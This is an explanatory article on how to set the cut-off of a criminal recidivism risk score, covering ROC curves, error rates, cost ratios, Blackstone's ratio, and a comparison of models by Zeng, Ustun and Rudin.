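# Choosing the cut-off of a criminal risk score: few false positives for sentencing, few missed cases for screening

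## Risk scores, error rates and the ROC curve

A recidivism score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, recharged or reconvicted within a set period, such as two years. Courts, parole boards and probation services use these scores, especially in the United States but also in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) traces the practice to the 1920s, when American researchers began to forecast success on parole from facts such as age, prior offences, employment and neighbourhood.

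Officials consult a score at several stages of a criminal case. Before trial, a judge may look at it when deciding whether to release a defendant or set bail. At sentencing, it can affect whether the person goes to prison or serves the sentence in the community, how long the sentence is, and conditions such as electronic tagging. A parole board may use it to decide on early release. Probation officers use it to decide how closely to supervise someone and whom to send to treatment.

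Most of the tools behind these scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), seems to work in a similar additive way, though the company publishes little about it. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire from the 1990s, is among the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation. Modern machine learning is rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one working system built on it, at Pennsylvania's parole board, in *Man and Machine*, their review of AI in judicial decisions.

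### From a score to "high risk"

To use a risk score for a decision, somebody must pick a cut-off, the value above which a person counts as high risk. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), the raw PSA score for new criminal activity runs from 0 to 13 and the COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Neither scale has a built-in point where high risk begins. Northpointe grouped the COMPAS values into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10), but a court that wanted only two groups could split the scale at any point, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) examines each possible split.

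Other tools give a probability, but users still have to decide whether a 35 percent chance of rearrest is high, for example, or whether the cut-off should be lower for violent crime than for theft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a normative question that the data cannot settle. Zeng and colleagues say that in practice users pick their thresholds arbitrarily, for example calling anyone under 30 percent low risk, anyone from 30 to 60 percent medium, and anyone above that high.

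### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

With a single cut-off, the tool either flags a person as high risk or does not. At the end of the follow-up period, everyone falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a flagged person who reoffends, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. A false negative is an unflagged person who reoffends, and a true negative is an unflagged person who does not. "Reoffends" here means whatever event the records count, usually a new arrest or conviction.

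Several rates come out of these four counts, and they differ mainly in what goes in the denominator:

- The true positive rate is the share of people who go on to reoffend whom the tool flagged: true positives divided by all reoffenders. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged: false positives divided by all non-reoffenders. It equals one minus what medical writers call specificity.
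- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend: true positives divided by everyone flagged.
- The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffends, flagged or not.
- The error ratio is the number of false positives for each false negative.

Official texts can be unclear about the denominator of an error rate. One state's regulation on its recidivism scale, reproduced in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), explains the false positive rate as "how many people were predicted to recidivate but did not recidivate". This describes a count, and a reader could easily take it to mean the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, which differs from the false positive rate and is often much larger.

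Lowering the cut-off flags more people, which raises both the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders flagged). Each cut-off has its own pair of rates, called its operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the lower left corner, where the tool flags nobody, to the upper right, where it flags everybody. If the score predicts no better than chance, the curve follows the diagonal between these corners. A better score gives a curve that bows towards the upper left.

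The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the ROC curve in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A 2022 review by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73.

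### One score, three cut-offs

This example uses 1,000 people, of whom 200 will reoffend and 800 will not, and a score with an AUC of 0.70. A base rate of 20 percent is realistic for some outcomes. Among the 33,796 released American prisoners whom Zeng and colleagues studied, 19.1 percent were arrested within three years for a violent offence such as robbery or aggravated assault.

Calculating error rates from an AUC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The usual one is that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with the same spread but a higher average for reoffenders. The distance between the two averages then depends only on the AUC. For an AUC of 0.70, the conversion table in Salgado's (2018) *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* gives a distance of 0.741 standard deviations, which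 means the two curves overlap heavily.

Scores here are measured in standard deviations from the non-reoffenders' average. A false positive rate of 5 percent requires a cut-off of 1.645, because 5 percent of a normal curve lies above that point. The reoffenders' average is 0.741, about 0.90 below the cut-off, so only 18 percent of their curve lies above it. The tool flags about 37 of the 200 reoffenders, along with 40 of the 800 others.

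At a false positive rate of 30 percent, the cut-off drops to 0.524, a little below the reoffenders' average score. About 59 percent of reoffenders score above the cut-off. The tool now flags about 117 reoffenders and 240 others.

To catch 95 percent of reoffenders, the tool needs a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below their average score, at about −0.90. Just under 82 percent of non-reoffenders also score above that cut-off, so the tool flags 190 reoffenders and about 653 non-reoffenders.

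All three cut-offs lie on the same curve. The table lists them in order, between the two corners where the curve begins and ends.

| Operating point | False positive rate | True positive rate | Reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody flagged | 0% | 0% | 0 | 200 | 0 | none |
| High cut-off | 5% | 18% | 37 | 163 | 40 | 48% |
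| Middle cut-off | 30% | 59% | 117 | 83 | 240 | 33% |
| Low cut-off | 82% | 95% | 190 | 10 | 653 | 23% |
| Everybody flagged | 100% | 100% | 200 | 0 | 800 | 20% |

The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because each lower cut-off wrongly flags more people for every additional reoffender it catches. The high cut-off catches 37 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 people, or roughly one for each. Moving to the middle cut-off catches 80 more reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 more people, or 2.5 for each. Moving from the middle to the low cut-off wrongly flags more than five people for each additional reoffender caught. The ratio of false positives to missed reoffenders rises from 1:4 at the high cut-off to nearly 3:1 at the middle one and about 65:1 at the low one.

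The high cut-off has a false positive rate of only 5 percent, meaning it flags 5 percent of the people who do not reoffend. Yet 52 percent of the people it flags do not reoffend, because non-reoffenders outnumber reoffenders four to one.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, does not help in choosing a cut-off either. The high cut-off classifies 797 people in 1,000 correctly, the middle one 677 and the low one 337, but flagging nobody would classify 800 correctly. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, 0.7 percent of prisoners were arrested for murder or manslaughter, so a model that never predicts such an arrest would be 99.3 percent accurate but identify none of those arrested.

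Two equal bell curves are a simplification, but they fit at least one real tool closely. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec, a tool developed in Sweden, on 1,770 people and measured an AUC of 0.71 over two years. At three of the study's cut-offs, the false positive rates were 23, 46 and 73 percent, and the tool caught 49, 77 and 93 percent of those who reoffended. At the same false positive rates, two equal bell curves with that AUC would give 52, 75 and 92 percent.

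### What the AUC leaves out

Every row of the table has the same AUC, 0.70, because the AUC describes the whole curve. It therefore cannot be used to choose between the cut-off that flags 77 people and the one that flags 843. It also includes parts of the curve that no agency would use. Comparing two tools by AUC can mislead too, because their curves can cross. Zeng and colleagues warn that, except in extreme cases, the tool with the higher AUC is not necessarily the more accurate one at the operating point an agency plans to use.

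A change in the base rate also leaves the AUC the same but changes the share of flags that are correct. At the same high cut-off, the score flags about 92 reoffenders and 25 others per 1,000 people in a group where half reoffend, so 79 percent of its flags are correct. In a group where a tenth reoffend, it flags about 18 reoffenders and 45 others per 1,000, and 29 percent are correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives similar approximate figures for an AUC of 0.70, with 70 percent of flags correct at a base rate of one half and 25 percent at one tenth.

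Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates later observed. If a tool gives a group of people a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent of them should reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. When OxRec was first applied to English data, violent reoffending was two to three times the predicted rate, partly because the English records counted police suspicions as well as convictions. At that ratio, people with a predicted risk of 15 percent would have reoffended at a rate of 30 to 45 percent. Beaudry and colleagues corrected the model by raising its baseline and rescaling its predictions, which left the order of the scores, and so the AUC, unchanged. Any cut-off stated as a probability depends on a calibration check, but only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported one.

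### The rule

The AUC cannot determine the operating point, so the choice has to depend on the decision the score is used for. Zeng and colleagues, who trained models at many points along the curve, explain that models for sentencing need a low false positive rate, to avoid predicting that a low-risk person will reoffend, while models for screening need a high true positive rate, to capture as many high-risk people as possible. Screening here means a first sorting that decides who gets closer assessment, supervision or services.

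They offer the rule as an illustration and argue for it only briefly. Later in the same paper, they contradict it. After presenting models that may suit screening, most of them chosen to keep the false positive rate at or below 50 percent, they write that sentencing would need "a much higher TPR". On a given curve, a much higher true positive rate brings a higher false positive rate. The later passage is most likely a slip, since they give a reason only for the earlier one.

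Under this rule, a sentencing court would choose a cut-off near the 5 percent row for the 1,000 people, and a screening programme would choose one near the 95 percent row. The court would miss 163 of the 200 reoffenders, and about half of those it treated as dangerous would not have reoffended. The screening programme would miss only 10 reoffenders, but it would flag 843 people and so do little to narrow the group.

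Other researchers reach similar positions by considering how a flag affects the person flagged. Fazel and colleagues call the false positive rate a key measure for sentencing because a flag can lead to prison instead of a community sentence, or to a longer term. They add that the risk of releasing dangerous people must also be considered. Beaudry and colleagues, writing about support and supervision after prison, think missed reoffenders are likely to be less acceptable than false positives. They would tolerate a false positive rate above 40 percent if the consequences are harmless, such as an offer of treatment. Neither group says how many false positives it would accept to avoid one missed reoffender, so an agency can work out which way to move along the ROC curve but not which cut-off to choose.

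## How the costs of the two errors fix a cut-off

An agency can calculate its cut-off if it can say how many false positives it would accept to avoid one missed reoffender. According to Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula for this in 1975 to find how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it again for machine learning, and economists now apply it to decisions about release before trial.

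### The rule for one person

Suppose a score gives a person a probability p of reoffending. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging someone who would not have reoffended, and C_FN the cost of failing to flag someone who does reoffend. These costs can be any kind of harm, as long as both are measured in the same unit. In this simple version, correct decisions cost nothing.

Flagging the person is an error with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person unflagged is an error with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

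p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Doubling both costs leaves the cut-off unchanged, so an agency needs only the cost ratio R, meaning how many times worse it judges a missed reoffender to be than a false positive. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, stress how much this helps in practice, since few people can put an absolute value on either error. The cut-off is 1/(1 + R). A medical example in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so doctors should operate when the risk exceeds 1/5, or 20 percent.

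Under this rule, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

An agency can also look for the best operating point for a whole group, and it will arrive at the same cut-off. If b is the base rate, the average cost of errors per person is

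C_FP × (1 − b) × false positive rate + C_FN × b × (1 − true positive rate).

Lowering the cut-off increases the first term and reduces the second. The two changes cancel out where the slope of the ROC curve equals

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b.

The slope is how many percentage points of true positive rate the agency gains for each extra point of false positive rate. The curve is steeper to the left of the best point, where lowering the cut-off reduces the average cost of errors, and flatter to the right, where lowering it raises that cost. Metz (1978), in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, used average cost in this way to find the best compromise between diagnostic errors. *Finding the Optimal Threshold* credits him with the geometric version, in which the best point is where the curve just touches a straight line of equal cost.

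The base rate b affects which point on the curve is best, through the term (1 − b)/b in the formula, although it is absent from the rule for one person. When reoffending is rare, this term is large, so the best point is on a steep part of the curve, near the lower left corner, where the tool flags few people.

Many studies don't consider costs and choose the point on the curve that lies furthest above the diagonal, where the slope is 1. This criterion is known as the Youden index. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that it amounts to setting the cut-off equal to the base rate, so it implies a cost ratio that changes from group to group, whether or not the researchers agree with that ratio. In a group where 20 percent reoffend, a miss counts as four times as bad as a false positive. For the murder and manslaughter arrests that Zeng and colleagues studied, where the base rate was 0.7 percent, a miss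 would count as about 142 times as bad.

### The 1,000 people again

The earlier example has 200 reoffenders among 1,000 people and two equal bell curves. In that example, the odds of reoffending slightly more than double with each standard deviation of score, and someone with the average score of a non-reoffender has a 16 percent chance of reoffending. The 9 percent cut-off therefore falls at a score of −0.87, the 50 percent cut-off at 2.24 and the 91 percent cut-off at 5.35. The table gives the results for three cost judgements.

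| Judgement about costs | Cut-off | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Reoffenders missed | False positives per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 10 times worse | 9% | 189 | 645 | 11 | about 60 |
| The two errors are equally bad | 50% | 13 | 10 | 187 | about 0.05 |
| A false positive is 10 times worse | 91% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

If a miss is 10 times worse than a false positive, the cut-off is close to the low one that a screening programme might use, and the tool flags 834 people. If the two errors are equally bad, it flags 23. If a false positive is 10 times worse than a miss, it flags nobody, because with this score fewer than one person in two million would have a risk above the cut-off of 91 percent.

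The total cost of the errors helps show whether the score is worth using. If each false positive counts as 1 and each miss as 10, the total cost is about 753 at the 9 percent cut-off and 800 if everybody is flagged, so the score reduces the cost by only 6 percent. If both errors count as 1, the total is 197 at the 50 percent cut-off and 200 if nobody is flagged. The score helps much more when the agency's cut-off is near the base rate. If a miss counts as 4 and a false positive as 1, the best cut-off is 20 percent, where the total is 569, compared with 800 for flagging everybody or nobody.

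This is a problem for the rule that sentencing should aim for a low false positive rate. The high cut-off in the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 5 percent, corresponds to a 39 percent risk of reoffending. A court that chose it would be treating a miss as about 1.6 times as bad as a false positive. A court that thought the errors equally bad would need a false positive rate of just over 1 percent, and a court that thought false positives much worse would not use the score at all. The result also depends on how many people in the group reoffend. Where half do, the same cut-off corresponds to a 72 percent risk and would suit a court that thinks a false positive 2.6 times as bad as a miss.

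### The cost ratio, the error ratio and Blackstone's ratio

When a miss is 10 times worse than a false positive, the cut-off is a risk of 9 percent, where there are about 10 non-reoffenders for each reoffender. The table shows about 60 false positives per miss, rather than 10, because this ratio counts everyone on both sides of the cut-off. It therefore also depends on how many people there are at each level of risk. With the same score and cost ratio, a group with a base rate of 5 percent would have about 3 false positives per miss.

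DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that telling jurors to convict only when they are at least 91 percent sure can produce any ratio of errors, even one with more innocent people convicted than guilty people acquitted. Lawyers often derive the 91 percent standard from the principle that it is better for 10 guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, since 10/11 is about 0.91. The actual ratio of errors depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty.

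He blamed the wish for a particular error ratio, and a lottery shows why that wish is misplaced. If an agency flagged 200 of the 1,000 people at random, it would wrongly flag 160 and miss 160. The two errors would be equal in number, even though the agency had used no information about anyone. An error ratio can describe what a tool does, but an agency that aims for one may accept a worse tool or cut-off to get it.

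The ten-to-one figure comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) cites Matthew Hale for five to one and John Fortescue for twenty to one. Blackstone's ratio counts misses per false positive, the inverse of a risk score's error ratio, and it concerns guilt for a past act, whereas a risk score predicts a future one.

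His sentence is also ambiguous, because it can describe either how often each error should occur or how bad each error is. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court took the second view in 1970, when he called a wrongful conviction "far worse" than a wrongful acquittal. Only the second meaning gives a cost ratio from which to set a cut-off.

The ratio of missed cases to false positives is easy to confuse with the ratio of correct to incorrect convictions. Pi and colleagues defend the link between the 91 percent standard and the ten-to-one ratio with an imagined prosecutor who charges 100 people, each about 91 percent likely to be guilty. All 91 guilty people accept a plea deal, and all nine innocent people go to trial and lose. Pi and colleagues conclude that the errors are in the desired ratio of 10 to 1, but the example has nine false positives and no misses, since no guilty person escaped.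 The ratio of 91 to nine compares correct with incorrect convictions, which gives the positive predictive value.

Bushway, in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, estimated one ratio of each kind. The first is based on 63 murders reported in Chicago in 1979, for which the police identified 89 suspects and courts convicted 29 people. Assuming that all the suspects were guilty and that one of the convictions was wrong, 61 guilty people escaped conviction for one innocent person convicted. If each murder had only one killer, the figure falls to 35. This is a ratio of error frequencies, and a jury could not use it to decide how sure it must be to convict.

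Bushway's other estimate concerns employers who refuse to hire anyone with a prison record in order to avoid a homicide at work. He inferred a cost ratio from this policy and the rate at which people with such records kill. To justify the policy, employers would have to believe that one missed killer costs at least as much as 930 people wrongly turned away.

If a court applied Blackstone's ratio as a cost ratio to the 1,000 people, it would need the 91 percent cut-off and would flag nobody. Whether it should is debatable. Everyone a court sentences already has a conviction, and giving a guilty person a longer term is a lesser wrong than punishing an innocent one. But the court would be imposing the extra time for an offence that has not happened.

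### When the measure harms everyone it touches

The simple rule assumes that correct decisions have no costs, which is wrong for most court decisions. Someone imprisoned because of a high score loses the same months of freedom whether or not he would have reoffended, and the state pays the same for his cell. Flagging someone who would reoffend also does not always prevent the offence.

The general formula uses the costs of all four outcomes, with C_TP for a correct flag and C_TN for a correct decision not to flag:

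cut-off = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

The numerator is the extra cost of flagging someone who would not reoffend. The second bracket in the denominator is the extra cost of not flagging someone who would. DeKay insists on differences like these because harm and benefit have no natural zero point, so calling one outcome twice as bad as another is as meaningless as calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

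Suppose now that a measure does harm H to everyone who undergoes it, and that it prevents a share e of reoffending, where each offence does harm D. The costs are then:

- a false positive costs H;
- a correct flag costs H + (1 − e) × D, because some flagged people reoffend anyway;
- a miss costs D;
- a correct decision not to flag costs nothing.

Putting these into the general formula, H cancels out of the denominator and the rule becomes

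p > H / (e × D).

The measure is worth using on a person when the harm it is expected to prevent, p × e × D, is greater than the harm it causes.

Doctors use an equivalent rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) concerns patients who have had a blood clot in a vein and may have another. Anticoagulant drugs prevent some recurrences but cause bleeding. The older medical formula is for a disease that the patient either has or does not have, and Dominitz and Manski likewise assume that treatment does not affect whether the disease occurs. Neither fits a drug that prevents the event itself, so Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents, and recommend treatment when the patient's risk without it exceeds the result. Patients can give extra weight to bleeding or to clots in this formula. Reoffending resembles a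 second clot, because prison or a treatment programme is meant to prevent the event that the score predicts.

The table below compares the two rules for the same 1,000 people, using invented values for H, D and e. In the simple rule, H is the cost of a false positive and D is the cost of a miss.

| Measure | H as a share of D | Share of offences prevented (e) | Simple rule: cut-off and people flagged | H/(eD) rule: cut-off and people flagged |
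|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra prison time that prevents every offence | 1/2 | 100% | 33%, 134 people | 50%, 23 people |
| Extra prison time that prevents half | 1/2 | 50% | 33%, 134 people | 100%, nobody |
| Services that prevent one offence in 10 | 1/100 | 10% | 1%, everybody | 10%, 798 people |
| Services that prevent one offence in 50 | 1/100 | 2% | 1%, everybody | 50%, 23 people |

For prison, the correction is large because H is large. The second row is more realistic, since a year in prison covers only half of a two-year follow-up period. If prison also makes people more likely to offend after release, e falls further, and once it reaches zero, no cut-off can justify the extra time on these grounds. Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions cover this case. If a wrong decision costs no more than the right one, the best policy is to give everyone the same label, whatever their score.

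For services, the result depends mostly on whether they work. An offer that burdens people little can still be pointless, as the last row shows. If a service helps people who would not have reoffended, H is negative and the agency should offer the service to everyone. A score is then useful only when there are too few places, in which case H includes the benefit lost by whoever would otherwise have had the place.

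Some officials may argue that harm to a person who would have reoffended should not count. The rule then becomes p > H/(H + eD), which lowers the cut-off in the second row of the table from 100 percent to 50. The argument for counting the harm is that the person has not yet committed the predicted offence and has been punished for the earlier one.

Pi and colleagues object that the cost of a false acquittal is the lost benefit of a correct conviction, so the four-cost formula counts the same thing twice. They are right that the simple rule, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), is enough if C_FN already means the net loss from leaving a reoffender unflagged. Here that net loss is eD − H, and the rule also gives H/(eD). It gives the wrong cut-off when C_FN is set to the full harm of the offence.

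Elkan found a related error in a set of German loan data. Its cost table gives a bank a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank has the same money after refusing a loan whoever applied, so the two refusals should have the same entry. The error distorts the bank's total costs but not its cut-off, because under both the original and corrected tables the bank should refuse loans when the risk of default is above one in six. With prison, the error does move the cut-off, because prison itself does harm.

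This also assumes that e is the same for everybody. Two people with the same risk may respond differently to treatment, and the one who responds better has the stronger claim to it. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, avoid this by predicting how much a treatment lowers each patient's risk and comparing that reduction, p × e, with H/D. A recidivism score alone does not allow this comparison, because it supplies only p.

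### Costs that differ and probabilities that are wrong

The harm done by each error varies from case to case, but an agency that uses one cut-off for everyone treats it as constant. One defendant may lose a job and custody of a child because of detention, while another loses much less. The harm done by offences varies even more. If a theft does a tenth of the harm of an assault, the H/(eD) rule sets a cut-off ten times as high, so 8 percent for assault becomes 80 percent for theft.

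*Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets all four costs vary with a person's characteristics, which gives each person a separate cut-off, and applies the method to pretrial detention. Multiplying the weight of every outcome for a disadvantaged group by the same factor does not change the group's cut-offs, because the factor cancels out of the formula. They change only if the weight of false positives changes relative to the weight of misses.

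Ignoring such differences can be worse than having no data. Dominitz and Manski considered four groups whose correct cut-offs are 90, 70, 30 and 10 percent. They calculated maximum regret, the largest average loss in welfare that could occur under any pattern of risk, compared with the best possible decisions. Welfare runs from 0 to 1. If the probabilities are known perfectly, maximum regret is zero with a separate cut-off for each group and 0.28 with the best single cut-off. A decision-maker who knew the four cut-offs but had no data on risk could keep it to 0.20. But courts cannot easily use individual cut-offs, because somebody would have to decide how much each defendant's liberty is worth, and rules that vary from person to person are harder to check for favouritism.

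The predicted probabilities may also be wrong, as OxRec's were in England before Beaudry and colleagues corrected them. An agency that considered a miss 10 times worse than a false positive would have chosen a cut-off of about 9 percent. Using that cut-off with the uncorrected model would have meant treating a miss as only about three to four and a half times worse, because the real risks were two to three times the predicted ones.

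Dominitz and Manski show that when the prediction model is correct, one team can estimate the probabilities and another can use the formula to choose the cut-off later without making the decisions worse. When the model has the wrong form, the formula's cut-off may no longer be the best one. In their calculations with four groups, where the formula's cut-off was 50 percent, a logistic regression had a maximum regret of 0.31 at that cut-off and 0.26 at the best alternative, compared with 0.50 for deciding without data. Once they assumed that risk never falls as the predictor rises, the logistic regression's maximum regret fell to 0.05, and changing the cut-off brought no improvement. Most recidivism tools similarly assume that more points mean more risk, so checking that assumption and the calibration probably matters more than adjusting the formula.

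Sometimes officials know only that a person's risk lies within some range. Dominitz and Manski's rule for deciding whether to act is to compare the middle of that range with the cut-off, which minimizes the worst possible loss. A person whose risk lies between 20 and 60 percent would count as 40 percent.

### Whether the harms belong on one scale

Some critics reject setting a cut-off by weighing the costs of the two errors. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 against stating a tolerable rate of error for criminal trials. He thought that insisting on the greatest certainty reasonably attainable respects the accused as a person by "refusing to sacrifice him to the interests of others". The objection applies at least as strongly to risk scores, because setting their cut-off means weighing a person's liberty against offences that have not happened.

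Pi and colleagues answer that the law stopped requiring certainty long ago. English juries once had to acquit on any doubt, and the standard of reasonable doubt replaced that rule because it accepts some risk of error. They add that a vague standard tends to help the prosecution, so defendants may gain from a numerical one. This answers the complaint about stating an error rate openly, but it does not show that one person's imprisonment and another person's injury can be added together.

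Tribe also objected that the cost of an error might itself depend on the probability of guilt, for example because convicting an innocent person seems worse when the evidence was weak. He thought that the formula could then give more than one cut-off. DeKay showed that it gives only one if the costs change linearly with the probability. The net gain from convicting is negative when the probability is zero and positive when it is one, and in between it follows a curve with a single bend, which can cross zero only once.

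Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, calls Blackstone's ratio an ill-conceived way to set the standard of proof. He would instead compare an innocent person's risk of a false conviction with the same person's risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. This makes the harms easier to compare, because one person faces both. It works less well for risk scores, because people with criminal records face nearly all the risk of a false positive, while the risk of becoming a victim is spread much more widely.

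Any cut-off implies a cost ratio, which is how much worse one error is than the other. Vickers and colleagues observe that a patient who is undecided about a treatment that lowers the risk of an event by 5 percentage points is in effect treating the event as about 20 times worse than the treatment. Similarly, an agency that detains people above a 39 percent risk is acting as if a miss were 1.6 times worse than a false positive, even if nobody there has discussed it. Philadelphia's probation department wrote its cost ratio into its forecasting model, and researchers have surveyed the public about how bad jail is compared with being a victim of crime.

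This reply works against officials who use a score but decline to compare the harms, but not against someone who thinks a predicted offence can never justify a longer sentence. That person sets no cut-off from which we could infer how they weigh the two errors. They would reject using the score in sentencing however accurate it became.

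## Which points on the curve real models can reach

A cost ratio determines which point on the ROC curve an agency should aim for, but the agency also needs a model that performs well at that point. The model's performance there depends on how developers train it and how well the available records predict future offending.

### Three ways to reach a chosen point

The simplest way to reach different points on the curve is to build one score and move its cut-off. Every point then comes from the same ranking of people, so a lower cut-off flags everyone a higher one flags, plus some others. A court that buys a finished score such as COMPAS can only move the cut-off.

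A developer can also weight the two errors differently during training. Ordinary training minimizes the total number of mistakes. If each missed reoffender counts as 19 mistakes instead of one, the resulting model will miss fewer reoffenders but produce many more false positives. Other weights produce models at other points on the curve. Philadelphia's probation forecasts use this method.

When a model estimates everybody's risk correctly, moving its cut-off and retraining it with different weights flag the same people. A weight of 19 treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false positive, which gives a cut-off of 1/20, or 5 percent. The results differ when a model is too simple to be right about everyone, because the weights then determine where on the scale it is most accurate. Training with a weight of 19 rewards a model for separating a 4 percent risk from a 6 percent risk, which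 doesn't help a court interested in risks above 50 percent. However, separately trained models may rank people differently. The sentencing model could flag someone the screening model does not, and a court would struggle to justify that to him.

The third way is to cap one error and minimise the other, for example by maximising the true positive rate while keeping the false positive rate at or below 30 percent. Officials may find a cap easier to agree on than a cost ratio, but any cut-off chosen this way still implies a cost ratio. A model that meets the cap during development may also exceed it on new people. One model that Zeng and colleagues selected under a 50 percent cap had a false positive rate of 49.7 percent during development and 51.1 percent on prisoners outside the training data.

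Some programmes have a fixed number of places, which sets the cut-off. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model for a team that can contact 100 people a month. The researchers compared models by how many of the 100 people each model scored highest had a new jail booking within a year, and chose a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Among the 5 percent of people with the highest scores, 46 percent had a new booking, compared with 2 percent among the 5 percent with the lowest scores.

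### The 1,026 models of Zeng, Ustun and Rudin

In 2013 criminologists disagreed about whether recidivism prediction needed modern machine learning. Berk and Bleich thought it brought substantial gains in accuracy, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden saw no real advantage over older methods such as logistic regression. Zeng and colleagues thought the answer depended on which part of the ROC curve a decision required, so they used weighted training to compare methods along the whole curve.

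Their data came from a US Justice Department study of people who left prison in 15 states in 1994. They kept the 33,796 prisoners who had an original sentence of at least a year and met a few other conditions. Each prisoner had 48 yes-or-no entries, such as whether he was aged 18 to 24 at release or had at least five earlier arrests. The entries did not include race, and the records had nothing on employment or family history. Fewer than 14 percent of prisoners had a valid entry for drug treatment.

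The researchers predicted six outcomes, each an arrest within three years of release. For each one they tried nine methods:

- two forms of logistic regression, called lasso and ridge;
- random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees, which are often accurate but hard to interpret;
- three methods that produce a single decision tree or a list of rules (CART, C5.0 trees and C5.0 rules);
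- their own method, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), which produces a short table of points.

Each method was trained with 19 pairs of error weights, which made 6 × 9 × 19 = 1,026 models. Data from two thirds of the prisoners was used for training and the rest for testing. Each method's ROC curve consists of its 19 operating points on the test group.

The standard weights, which went up to 19 to 1, did not work for rare outcomes. A weight of 19 to 1 implies a cut-off of 5 percent, far above the base rate for murder or manslaughter, so every method produced models that flagged nobody or everybody. The researchers switched to weights between 79 and 399 to 1 for that outcome.

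| Arrest for | Base rate | Best AUC | SLIM | Random forest | Single trees and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.63 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50–0.51 |
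| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For arrests of any kind, eight of the nine methods had an AUC of 0.72 or 0.73. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when many different models fit the same data about equally well.

For drugs and general violence, which were rarer, no weighting gave the single trees and rules a high true positive rate. For the three rarest outcomes, nearly all of them predicted that nobody would be arrested, which is the lower left corner of the ROC curve, so a screening programme could not have used them. The algorithms that build these trees add one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that step. With rare offences, a single question rarely helps much. Even among prisoners with an earlier arrest for domestic violence, only 13 percent were arrested for it again. Zeng and colleagues blame this step-by-step search and think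 that better optimised trees might avoid the problem.

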